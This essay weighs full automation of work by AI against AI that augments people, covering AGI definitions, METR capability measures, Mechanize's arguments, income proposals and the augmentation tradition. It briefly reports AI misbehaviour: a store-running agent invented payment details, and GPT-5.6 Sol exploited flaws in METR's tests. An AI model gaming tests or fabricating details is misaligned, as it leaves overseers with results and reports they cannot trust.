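# Should general-purpose AI do everything for people? The competing views and what the public wants

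## What "doing everything" would mean

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that can do most or all of the work people now do. Such a system is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). People disagree sharply about whether AGI should take over that work, partly because they use vague language. For example, "AI will do everything" can mean a forecast about jobs or a plan for who runs the country.

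### The terms

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This covers only work that someone would pay for, and "most" doesn't specify how much of it. A system that only answers questions would not qualify, however good its answers, because it is not autonomous. Other definitions are looser or stricter. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, traces them back to 1997, when an early version covered systems usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed five levels, the lowest of which matches an unskilled person. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre reserves "full AGI" for a system that can do every cognitive task the most capable people do, without help or oversight.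 The definitions broadly describe AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as people, but their wording varies enough that a survey result about "AGI" means little unless we know what the respondents read.

Whether AGI already exists also depends on how it is defined. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about that model. Outside researchers were unconvinced, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently a system learns its way around unfamiliar puzzle environments, but it used a layer of supporting software that rival developers cannot use. With the test's neutral software, it scored 62.7%. Neither score is much evidence of whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition, which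 concerns paid work.

Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some surveys call it "superhuman AI". An AGI might be no better than a good colleague, but a superintelligence could produce work that no person can check.

An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step instruction. For example, a chatbot acts as an agent when it picks a flight, books it and pays, but not when it only lists flights. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), a survey of American workers, defines agents more narrowly as systems that work through software tools and take no physical action, which excludes robots.

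Automation means that AI performs a task in place of a person, while augmentation means that AI helps a person perform or understand a task that the person still carries out or directs. The same software can do either. A machine translation augments a translator's work if she corrects it against the original, but it automates that work if a publisher prints it unread. The effect can also differ from one worker to another. A tool that lets one accountant do the work of three augments her work and may automate the work of two others.

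### Three readings of "everything"

The narrowest reading of "everything" is all paid work. This reading is close to OpenAI's charter and leaves out raising children, learning the piano and most of what people do for one another.

A wider reading of "everything" includes whatever a person asks for, paid or not. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 American adults about 45 uses of AI agents, including booking travel, managing money and comforting someone in distress. It cites usage research in which more than 70% of ChatGPT conversations had nothing to do with work. Someone can want AI to do everything in this sense without wanting it in the narrower sense. A retired woman, for example, might want an agent to deal with her insurer but still vote against an economy without jobs.

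The widest reading of "doing everything" also includes governing, with AI deciding laws, budgets and, ultimately, the direction humanity takes. Zvi Mowshowitz calls support for this "handoverism" and rejects it in *AI #197*, an issue of his AI newsletter. But he thinks that once a superintelligence exists, strong forces will push towards a handover, and that every known alternative looks worse in one way or another. If he is right, the readings would be harder to keep separate in practice than in theory.

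### Can, will and should

Performance tests can partly show whether AI can do a task. Whether it will do the task depends on cost, law, competition and what customers tolerate. Whether it should do the task depends on what people value and who bears the risk.

What AI can do sometimes differs from what it is used for. OpenAI abandoned the planned release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, so a capable system stayed out of use. AI is also sometimes given work it can't do well. Wheeler and colleagues describe a trial in which an AI agent ran a small store for a month. It invented payment details, priced goods below cost and gave discounts to customers who talked it into them.

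Objections to AI in a role divide the same way. A performance-based objection is that the AI is not yet good, cheap or safe enough, and it no longer applies if the AI improves enough. A principle-based objection applies however well the AI performs. For example, someone who opposes an AI judge because it makes mistakes may change her mind in five years, but better performance will not persuade someone who thinks that only a person may send another person to prison.

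### What a person hands over

A person who gives a task to AI can hand over up to four things. The first is the work itself, such as reading, drafting or booking. The second is understanding why the answer is what it is. The third is the decision to approve, change or refuse what the AI proposes. The fourth is the responsibility to answer for the result if it goes wrong.

Wheeler and colleagues divide delegation somewhat differently, into execution, collaboration, leadership and authority. Execution corresponds roughly to the work and authority to the decision. Their respondents often wanted an agent to do much of a task but wanted the final say themselves. The scheme has no separate category for understanding or responsibility. This is a gap because people can lose understanding without choosing to, more easily than they can lose the work, the decision or the responsibility.

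Their paper opens with an imagined morning in which a woman called Maya approves four small things with a tap, including a reply to her landlord and a cheaper flight. Then the agent offers to adjust her blood-pressure medication based on last night's readings, and she hesitates. She gives up nothing she cares about by approving the flight with a tap, but approving the medication change that way would leave the decision hers in name only, unless she could tell a good adjustment from a bad one.

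Responsibility is the hardest of the four to give to a machine. Software cannot lose a licence or pay damages, so if one person stops being responsible, either someone else must be, such as the doctor or the developer, or nobody is.

### The Human Agency Scale

Shao and colleagues devised the Human Agency Scale, which grades tasks by how much human involvement they need. It runs from H1, where the AI works alone, to H5, where continuous human involvement is essential. By contrast, the scale engineers already use for self-driving cars runs from zero to five and measures how much the car does.

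Suppose a blood test shows that a sixty-year-old man has an above-normal level of PSA, a protein that the prostate makes. The cause may be cancer, an infection or a harmless enlargement of the prostate. He could repeat the test, have a scan, have a biopsy (in which a doctor removes small samples of tissue) or wait. A biopsy can cause bleeding and infection, and it may find a slow-growing cancer that would never have troubled him. The right choice therefore depends partly on medicine and partly on which of these risks he minds most.

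- **H1: the agent handles the task entirely on its own.** The system reads the result alongside his records, settles on a scan, books it and sends him the appointment. No doctor looks at the case first.
- **H2: the agent needs minimal human input to do its best.** The system asks him whether he has had a recent infection, then proposes the scan. His doctor confirms it with a click.
- **H3: the agent and the person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.** The system estimates the chance of cancer and the risks of each option. The doctor examines him and corrects one estimate, because she knows something about his family that is not in the records. The recommendation comes out of both.
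- **H4: the agent requires human input to complete the task.** The doctor leads. The system summarises the guidelines and his past results, but it can get no further until she has examined him and he has said how well he could live with not knowing.
- **H5: the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.** Doctor and patient work through the choice themselves. She uses the system to look up a figure or plot his earlier tests, and directs it at every step.

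Shao and colleagues treat H1 and H2 as suited to automation and H3 to H5 as suited to augmentation. They add that a higher level is not necessarily better. For example, few people would want H5 for a reminder that a test is due.

The researchers use the scale to measure what workers want, but the survey asked how much collaboration with the AI a worker would need "to complete this task effectively", which is a question about what the task requires. A doctor who thinks the AI could manage alone, but who would rather stay involved, has no obvious answer to choose. H3 also assumes that the pair does better than either partner working alone, which may be false for a given task.

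A level also doesn't determine who makes the decision or who is responsible for it. At H1 the man can still refuse the scan, and the clinic may still have to answer for a mistake, though nobody there exercised any judgement. At H2 the doctor formally makes the decision by clicking, but whether she actually makes it depends on whether she read the result. At H4 she does most of the thinking, but the patient may understand none of it and tell her to do whatever she thinks best, as patients did long before computers. The scale measures the involvement of the person whose job the task is, in this case the doctor, although the patient has more at stake.

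### How far AI has come by late 2026

The best-known measure of progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Since May 2026, METR has warned in its running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January took people eight hours or more. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November and included longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives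 second-hand figures from a report by The Information, which said that GPT-6 Astra now reaches about a working week and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model the company has released to outside users that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

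A horizon of a week does not mean that AI can do a week of anyone's job. METR notes that its tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade. Horizons also vary by field. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires looking at a computer screen than for software, though that comparison predates the newest models. Models also did poorly on the tasks in the November update that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited flaws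 in the tests so often that its score depended heavily on how the testers counted those runs.

Figures from real work are lower. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Ramez Naam applies a stricter standard of 80% success in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that agents meet it on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while extrapolations from METR's benchmark give lengths 33 to 41 times greater. Part of the gap arises because METR bases task length on how long newcomers to a task take, and insiders are up to ten times faster by estimates Naam mentions. Correcting for a full tenfold difference would still leave the extrapolated lengths three or four times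 greater. Naam makes a good case that the benchmark doesn't describe ordinary office work, but a weaker case against expecting change, since OpenAI's success rate on the longer tasks more than doubled in seven months.

Even inside AI companies, people have handed AI much more of the work than of the decisions. OpenAI's researchers still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, were improving about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. Yet staff told METR that they use the models mainly as assistants, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders cannot fully check these findings because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,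 as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

People hold three broad positions on what to do with such systems as they improve. Some want AI to take over all the work it can do, so that nobody has to work for a living. Others want companies to build AI that extends what people can do and understand, with people still doing or directing the work. Still others want limits on how capable and autonomous the systems people build may be, and on which decisions people may hand to them.

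## The case for letting AI do all the work

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil launched the start-up Mechanize in 2025. Its long-term goal, according to its website, is "the automation of all valuable work in the economy". The company sells AI developers simulated workplaces in which a model attempts tasks such as debugging an application, and the developers use the model's grades to train it.

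People with very different politics want, or at least expect, a future in which people don't have to work. Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, thinks work will become optional. The Irish philosopher John Danaher thinks most people would be better off without jobs. Aaron Bastani, a British communist writer, wants machines to do the work, and wants workers and the public to own them.

Three of the four arguments for full automation are reasons to think it would be good. The fourth is that it will happen whether or not it is good.

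### Delay costs lives and wealth

The argument from delay runs as follows:

1. Many people are dying or poor because nobody has yet invented, or made enough of, what would help them.
2. An economy that ran without human labour would invent and make those things much sooner.
3. Automating quickly would do less harm than leaving people to wait.
4. So people should automate all work as soon as they can.

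Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, expect cures that could greatly lengthen the lives of billions of people alive today. Part of their reasoning is that AI could enlarge the workforce, since a person takes about twenty years to raise and train, while a company can copy a digital worker whenever it has a computer to run it on. In a companion essay, *Life after work* (2025), they imagine trillions of digital workers and robots, and call a tenfold rise in output a very conservative estimate. They calculate that if US tax revenue rose in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult over $150,000 a year on average. According to Fortune (2026), Musk told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that AI and robotics are the only way to give everyone a very high standard of living.

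Delaying automation would lose more output the faster an automated economy grew. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates from data on US industry that such an economy could double its output about once a year. At that rate, a one-year delay would halve output at every later date while the doubling lasted.

In the preliminary draft *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) expect "weak links" to hold back growth, because production depends on many tasks and the slowest ones limit the whole. If a new drug takes ten years to reach patients and laboratory work takes up two of them, an AI that did the laboratory work instantly would still leave patients waiting eight years. The draft also contains some support for Mechanize. On individual tasks, machines' productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than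 people's, so the gain from handing over a task increases with time.

Both papers could be right, because Binder describes an economy with no human links left, while Jones and Tonetti consider the decades before that. But some links would stay slow even without human labour. Robots running a trial of a drug to prevent dementia would still have to wait to see who develops it.

Mechanize's founders give the least support for their premise that automating quickly would do less harm than waiting. They never consider in either of their two essays that people might lose control of the AI. In *You Better Mechanize*, Mowshowitz says he can see why they started the company, given their beliefs, but he rejects those beliefs, especially that AGI is relatively far off and that faster development wouldn't make its problems harder to solve.

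If the benefits of full automation would last a thousand years, and each year counted equally, a one-year delay would lose a thousandth of them. The delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of losing all the benefits by more than 0.1 percentage points. A seventy-year-old with heart failure might weigh the delay differently, because she may not live through the extra year. The argument against delay is therefore strongest for someone who cares mainly about people alive today.

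### Most work is a burden

Danaher makes a careful version of this argument in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He defines work as anything people do for pay or in the hope of it, which includes cooking for customers but not for friends. His premises are that most jobs make people's lives worse in ways that neither workers nor a well-meaning employer can easily fix, that machines could do those jobs, and that people could have an income without them. He concludes that most people would be better off if machines took over. The faults he finds include employers' power over workers, insecure contracts, unfair pay and work taking over evenings and weekends. An employer who tried to fix all this alone would often lose business to one who didn't.

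Danaher's argument is about paid work as an institution, so the fact that many people like their jobs doesn't refute it. A teacher who loves teaching could continue unpaid, but only if pupils still wanted her, and they might prefer an AI.

*Life after work*, by Barnett and colleagues, compares adult work with child labour and suggests that future laws may treat adult labour as superfluous or even inhumane. Farming families once needed their children's work, sometimes from the age of five. As machines made families richer, parents stopped sending children to work, and governments then built schools and outlawed most child labour. This history shows that people can come to see a normal kind of work as wrong. But the children had parents to support them and expected to earn their own living later. An adult without wages would depend on what she owned or on what a government chose to pay her.

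Danaher accepts the automation of paid work, but he doesn't want machines to do everything. He worries that if AI also makes the discoveries and solves the important problems, people will lose the connection between their own efforts and anything that matters. He considers two remedies. People could merge with machines to keep up, or they could devote themselves to games and other pursuits whose stakes they choose for themselves. He prefers the second.

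Musk predicts that work will be optional in ten to twenty years and guesses that money will eventually become irrelevant (Fortune, 2026). But he also warned in January of social unrest and a deeper crisis of meaning, since getting everything you want "means that your job won't matter" (Fortune, 2026).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also argued for a basic income, but in 2026 he stopped promising leisure. He said in July that technology had never delivered the four-hour work week and that he didn't expect AI to. He thinks that after superintelligence people will be "much busier" than they expected, and secretly happy about it (Tangermann 2026, *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI...*). That prediction is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's aim of building systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If OpenAI succeeds, people could stay busy only with unpaid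 activities, paid work that AI does worse, or work that customers want a person to do.

Altman has retreated on job losses too. In May he said AI would not cause a global "jobs apocalypse", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026). He had expected AI to hit entry-level office jobs much harder than it had. Thubron, in *Sam Altman is "delighted" his AI jobs apocalypse prediction was wrong*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI had been "pretty wrong on the social and economic implications" of its technology. At Stanford in October he again dismissed a jobs apocalypse but warned of substantial short-term disruption, according to Mint's *Sam Altman's 'chronic disappointment' with MBA students*. He remains confident in the technology, and said in the same talk that AI would do "huge numbers" of today's tasks better, faster and more cheaply,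 according to NDTV's *Sam Altman's "Chronic Disappointment" In MBA Students*.

### Keeping a person in charge can harm others

Mechanize's essays don't make this argument, but it might persuade someone who enjoys her job and doesn't feel poor. Suppose an AI that reads scans alone misses two cancers in a hundred. A radiologist who can overrule it misses four, because she sometimes overrules it when it is right. A hospital that keeps her in charge then misses twenty more cancers in every thousand, and the patients pay for it. In general terms:

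1. For some decisions, AI alone makes fewer harmful mistakes than a person does, even a person with AI's help.
2. The people who suffer from the mistakes are mostly not the people who make the decisions.
3. A decision-maker's wish to stay in charge doesn't justify extra harm to others.
4. So AI should make those decisions alone.

AI alone does better than a person working with AI on some tasks but not on others. Where it does, its better performance is a stronger argument against the doctor's authority than against the patient's. In the PSA example, an AI might estimate the risks better than any doctor, but the patient would still have to say which risk he minds more.

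The third premise also assumes that only the decision-maker wants a person in charge. A defendant may want a human judge for his own sake, so a court that gives him one isn't putting the judge's career ahead of his interests. Danaher welcomes the end of paid work but worries about people living under automated decisions they can't understand or influence.

Average error rates can also mislead. Radiologists make different mistakes from one another, but a hospital chain that relies on one AI system may repeat the same mistake at every site until someone notices.

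### Partial automation will not last

Many people hope to have the benefits of AI while keeping human workers, by building tools that assist them. Barnett and colleagues call this a false choice. Their argument is roughly this:

1. For almost every job, AI that does all of it will eventually cost less and scale better than AI that helps a person do it.
2. Companies and countries that automate fully will therefore outcompete the rest.
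3. No society can permanently forgo a technology that brings so large and quick an advantage.
4. So full automation will come, whatever anyone decides.

Supporters of letting AI do all the work give the example of cleaning rooms. A company could give a cleaner a vacuum or a robotic arm, but somebody would still have to be in each room. If the company built a robot that cleaned without help, it could make a thousand of them and clean a thousand rooms at once.

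The weak links that make delay look less harmful also strengthen this argument. If AI does nine tenths of a job, the worker can get through at most ten times as much, because she still has to do the remaining tenth. A rival company that automates that tenth too can grow as fast as it can buy machines. So the smaller the share of the work people still do, the more a company gains by automating it.

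Still, people don't always choose the cheapest producer. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the late 1990s, yet people still pay to watch people play. Altman used AI to answer his Slack messages and emails, then went back to answering some himself because, as he told the audience in May, people care about their interactions with people. Barnett and colleagues could reply that such cases will make up a small part of the economy. That may be right, but it would mean that AI will do most paid work rather than all of it, and how much remains depends on what people want from one another.

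Partial automation can also last a long time. Compilers are programs that turn a programmer's code into instructions a computer can run. They generate nearly all such instructions, yet software engineers still have jobs. Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* uses this example to argue that engineers won't all lose their jobs as soon as AI writes most of the code. In the long run, Mechanize's founders expect AI to do the rest of the engineer's job too, which no compiler could.

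The need to check AI's work may be a more lasting obstacle. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, so growth will come to depend on how much people can afford to check. This gives companies a reason to keep people, but companies can also save money by skipping the checks, and customers may not notice for years. Catalini and colleagues warn that unchecked AI could lead to a "Hollow Economy" of output that only seems useful. In that case, fully automated companies would outcompete the others while leaving their customers worse off, so their success would not show that full automation was better.

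### What past technologies show

Barnett and colleagues use history to support their claim about inevitability. They describe technology as a tree that people discover, in which each invention depends on earlier ones. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of making aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they met a civilisation that had developed separately for over ten thousand years, yet also had irrigation, currency, tax officials and a concept of zero.

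These cases are good evidence that no single inventor matters much, since people would have had telephones without Bell. They are weaker evidence that a society can't refuse an invention, because hardly anyone wanted to refuse aluminium or telephones. The Mexican example also shows how much timing matters. The Aztecs were on the same technological path as the Spanish, but they didn't yet have steel or ocean-going ships, and the Spanish conquered them within two years of arriving.

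Critics of the inevitability argument point to technologies that people did restrict, such as nuclear power and human cloning. The founders answer that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal, gas and hydroelectricity do the same job at a similar price. They accept that cloning is a counterexample, but say that it would take decades or centuries to give any country an advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation. They think the real tests are technologies with no substitute. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press but failed to stop Protestantism. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years.

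Their leading example is nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to stop them, but the record is more mixed. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Today nine do. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them, and Germany and Japan could build them but haven't. Governments didn't prevent nuclear weapons, but they have limited who has them, and no country has used them in war since 1945.

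Whether AI is easier or harder to limit than nuclear weapons depends partly on whether a model is still being trained or has already been released. Training the most capable models takes huge data centres, which inspectors could find, much as they look for plants that enrich uranium. But a finished model is a file, and once public it can spread as encryption software did. Incentives favour Mechanize's side, because a bomb earns its owner no money, while a company that automates successfully profits from the first day.

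The founders' rule is also hard to test. They say people can't forgo a technology with quick and overwhelming advantages. If people do forgo one, the founders can say its advantages were too small or too slow, as they do with cloning. To avoid this circular reasoning, someone would have to measure the advantages before knowing whether the restriction worked.

Even if full automation is inevitable, it may not be desirable. Barnett and colleagues recognise the difference and argue separately that full automation would be good. But they also say that the only real choice is whether to speed it up or wait for others to do so, when people could still influence the date, the safeguards and who owns the machines. By their own account, the date alone matters enormously, because each year of delay in finding cures would mean more deaths. They therefore can't dismiss the power to delay as trivial when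 they discuss human control. A forum essay, *human agency at stake*, makes a related point. It accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what limits human agency.

Recent events partly support both sides. Altman said in September 2026 that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra despite strong competitors. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Barnett and colleagues would predict, since they think people can delay a technology but not forgo it.

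### Who should own the machines

People who want machines to do all the work disagree about what people would live on. Barnett and colleagues expect wages to collapse, perhaps below what a person needs to survive. They think most people would still grow richer, because even a small pension fund or a house would be worth far more in a much richer economy, and governments would redistribute some of the remaining wealth. Their model is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens receive minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month. Under full automation, machines would take the migrants' place and all of humanity would live like the citizens. They admit that people with no capital might live badly or even starve. They consider this risk small for citizens of rich democracies, but don't say the same about people in poor countries.

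Musk would also leave the machines in private hands, but he wants the government to send people money. In April 2026 he called for a "universal HIGH INCOME" paid by federal cheques, and said it wouldn't cause inflation because AI and robots would produce goods faster than the money supply grew. Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) accepts that AI will push prices down but rejects the cheques. Even if Musk is right about inflation, that leaves open who would pay. If the machines' owners receive most of the income, the government would have to tax them, borrow or create the money.

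Altman has floated another idea, "Universal Basic Compute", which Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone "universal high income."* discusses alongside Musk's cheques. People would get a share of computing power as well as, or instead of, money. They could use it themselves or perhaps sell it, so they would hold a small part of what produces the wealth, whereas people who live on cheques depend on politicians to keep sending them.

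Bastani thinks private ownership is the problem. In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), he argues that automation and cheap solar power could bring the cost of many necessities close to zero, but that companies will use patents and monopolies to keep prices up. He wants governments to provide free housing, transport, healthcare and education, and to support worker-owned businesses. He prefers this to a basic income, which would leave people buying what they need from the same companies. Barnett and colleagues worry less about this, because they think the rich have only modest influence over politics. They cite the growth of social spending in developed countries, from under 10% of national income to between 15% and 35% over a century. Workers won much of that increase while employers still needed them, so the trend may not continue under full automation.

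Mechanize's technology may help Google, one of the largest companies in the world. Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, reported in August that the two companies were discussing a deal worth over $1.5 billion. According to Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026), the deal would combine hiring with a non-exclusive licence, so that Mechanize could keep supplying Google's rivals. Sina, citing Business Insider, reported in *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) that Google had completed the hiring by 12 September and that Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed he had been at Google DeepMind since August.

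## The case for AI that extends human ability and understanding

Barnett and colleagues treat AI that assists people as a stage on the way to AI that replaces them. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, whose *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) is the usual starting point for the augmentation tradition, partly agreed. He thought machines might eventually outdo the human brain at most of what it does, but he expected a long period first in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. He thought this period might last ten years or five hundred. Supporters of augmentation today want to prolong it or make it permanent.

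### Computers as aids to thought

Licklider once recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think. For example, he spent hours plotting graphs, then saw the answer at once. Computers were little help because a person had to work out the whole problem before a programmer could start. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, he imagines a commander trying to direct a battle this way, who formulates his problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer and next week receives a sheet of numbers twenty feet long.

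Licklider wanted computers to respond fast enough to help while a person was still deciding what to ask. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work. He divided the work this way largely because of what computers couldn't do in 1960. AI can now form hypotheses, so his division no longer settles which work people should keep.

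Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, put more weight on understanding. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) and the shorter *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), he aimed to help people understand complex problems faster and better, as well as solve them. He thought a person's ability comes from a whole system of language, tools, methods and training, so a new tool can change how someone thinks. To show this, he tied a pencil to a brick. People who had only such pencils would write less and probably organise their ideas differently. He also imagined a machine for copying and rearranging passages of text. With it, a writer could immediately try a new order for her argument, which she might not do if she had to retype ten pages.

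Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen applied the idea to machine learning in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017). In one of their examples, a model trained on thousands of fonts represents each font as a list of numbers. The average difference between the bold fonts and the others gives a direction in which fonts become bolder, and a designer can move any font along it with a slider. The model has learned how designers keep the hole in a bold "e" open, whereas thickening every line would fill it in. Someone who plays with the slider can therefore learn something about what makes a letter bold.

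Carter and Nielsen contrast this with asking a computer for an answer, which outsources the thought. *Cognitive Artifacts*, an essay on tools for thinking, quotes their call for tools that change "the operations and representations we use to think". The essay gives the abacus and Arabic numerals as examples of tools that people can internalise. A practised abacus user can put the abacus away and calculate on an imagined one. This suggests, as a rough test, that a tool has extended someone's understanding if they can do more without it than they could before they used it.

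The same chatbot can pass that test when one student asks why her proof fails, and fail it when another asks for the proof. Outsourcing is not always a loss, since few people want to understand how their tax software rounds numbers. Learning a new way to think also takes effort, which many users will avoid if they can get the answer immediately.

The interface designer Bret Victor read a draft of the article and told its authors he opposed their approach. Victor (2017) also questioned their claim that augmentation research had often competed with AI research for money and talent, because he couldn't think of any researchers torn between the two fields. If he is right, people who want augmentation need not oppose better models, but should care more about what people build with them.

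### The Turing Trap

Another reason to prefer augmentation, according to the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, is that it preserves workers' bargaining power. A worker can insist on a share of what she helps to produce because her employer can't produce it without her. If a machine can do everything she does, the employer can refuse, and her wage can't stay far above the machine's cost. If machines can replace most workers, people without capital lose income and political influence, because they can no longer withhold anything the powerful need. They then depend on whoever controls the machines and have little power to change the arrangement. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) named this situation after Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to test a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a person in conversation.

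Brynjolfsson also argues that augmentation creates more value than automation. If Daedalus, the inventor of Greek myth, had built machines to do all the work of his time, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, clay pots and horse-drawn carts, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the improvement in living standards since then has come from new things people learned to do, rather than from doing old tasks with less labour. This is a good argument against machines that only copy existing work. It is weaker against AGI, because a machine that can do all cognitive work could also invent new things such as vaccines.

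He thinks technologists, business executives and policymakers all have too much incentive to automate. Researchers use human performance as their benchmark. Executives can calculate what they would save by automating an existing job but have to guess what a new kind of job would earn. Governments often tax wages more heavily than machines.

### Pro-worker AI

Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), think governments can change these incentives. In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), they argue that companies can use AI to automate tasks or to make workers' expertise more useful, including by creating new tasks. They consider new tasks very important. Autor and other colleagues have estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had occupations that didn't exist in 1940. If companies had only automated during those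 decades, many of those workers would have had much less to do.

The three economists make five proposals for the United States:

- The government should tax the employment of workers and the ownership of equipment and algorithms at the same rate.
- Safety regulators should limit the surveillance of workers, and workers should have more say in how employers develop and use AI.
- Public funders should pay for research on technology that complements people, which private companies neglect.
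- The government should set up a centre of AI expertise that other agencies can consult.
- That centre should advise on whether products sold as aids to workers are good enough for public schools and healthcare.

As an example of such policies, *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025), a paper on AI and productivity, describes a possible subsidy for a tool that helps teachers adapt lessons to each pupil, rather than for software that replaces the teachers.

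The tax proposal would matter most where people and machines cost about the same. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and a 25% tax raises the cost of employing her to $62,500. A machine that does the same job costs $55,000, or $57,750 with a 5% tax. The company buys the machine, although it uses more resources than the worker. If both were taxed at 25%, the machine would cost $68,750 and the company would keep her. But if AI could do the work for $5,000, no plausible equal tax would save her job. Mechanize's founders expect AI to be that much cheaper in almost every job, so they could accept the tax reform and still expect full automation.

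The proposals on research and public purchasing could have a more lasting effect because they influence which products exist. Governments pay for much of the teaching and nursing in rich countries, and they don't have to choose the cheapest provider. But they would still need a way to tell whether a product complements workers, which is hard.

### Whose work counts

The main objection to favouring augmentation is that a tool that augments one accountant may cost two others their jobs. Whether it does depends on how much more accounting customers buy. Suppose three accountants get a tool that triples what each can do, and the price of accounting falls to a third. If customers buy three times as much, all three accountants keep their jobs. If they buy only twice as much, two accountants can do all the work and the third loses their job. If they buy five times as much, the firm has to hire two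 more. The tool is the same in each case, so nobody could tell which outcome would follow by examining the software or asking its users whether they liked it.

AI that extends one person's abilities can also take work from people in other occupations. A program that helps a nurse read scans takes work from a radiologist. The hospital may pay the nurse more and the radiologist less, and patients may get their results sooner. Similarly, an app that lets a tenant write a legal letter costs a solicitor a fee. In both cases, the people who lose income had been charging high prices for a skill that others lacked.

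This objection is a serious problem for anyone who wants to sort products into good and bad ones, but it weakens Brynjolfsson's argument less, because his concern is whether employers need people at all. An accountant who does the work of three can still ask for a raise or go on strike, but once the firm needs no accountants, nobody is left to do either. A colleague who has left has no such bargaining power unless he finds other work where he is needed. A policy for pro-worker AI would therefore have to be judged by wages and jobs across the economy, including those of people who never use the tool.

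### The versions from Meta and Microsoft

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's CEO, borrowed much of this language in July 2025 for a short letter called *Personal Superintelligence*. He promised each person a superintelligence to help them pursue their own goals, create things and become who they want to be. He contrasted this with the aim of others in the industry who, he wrote, want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work and have humanity live on handouts from the output.

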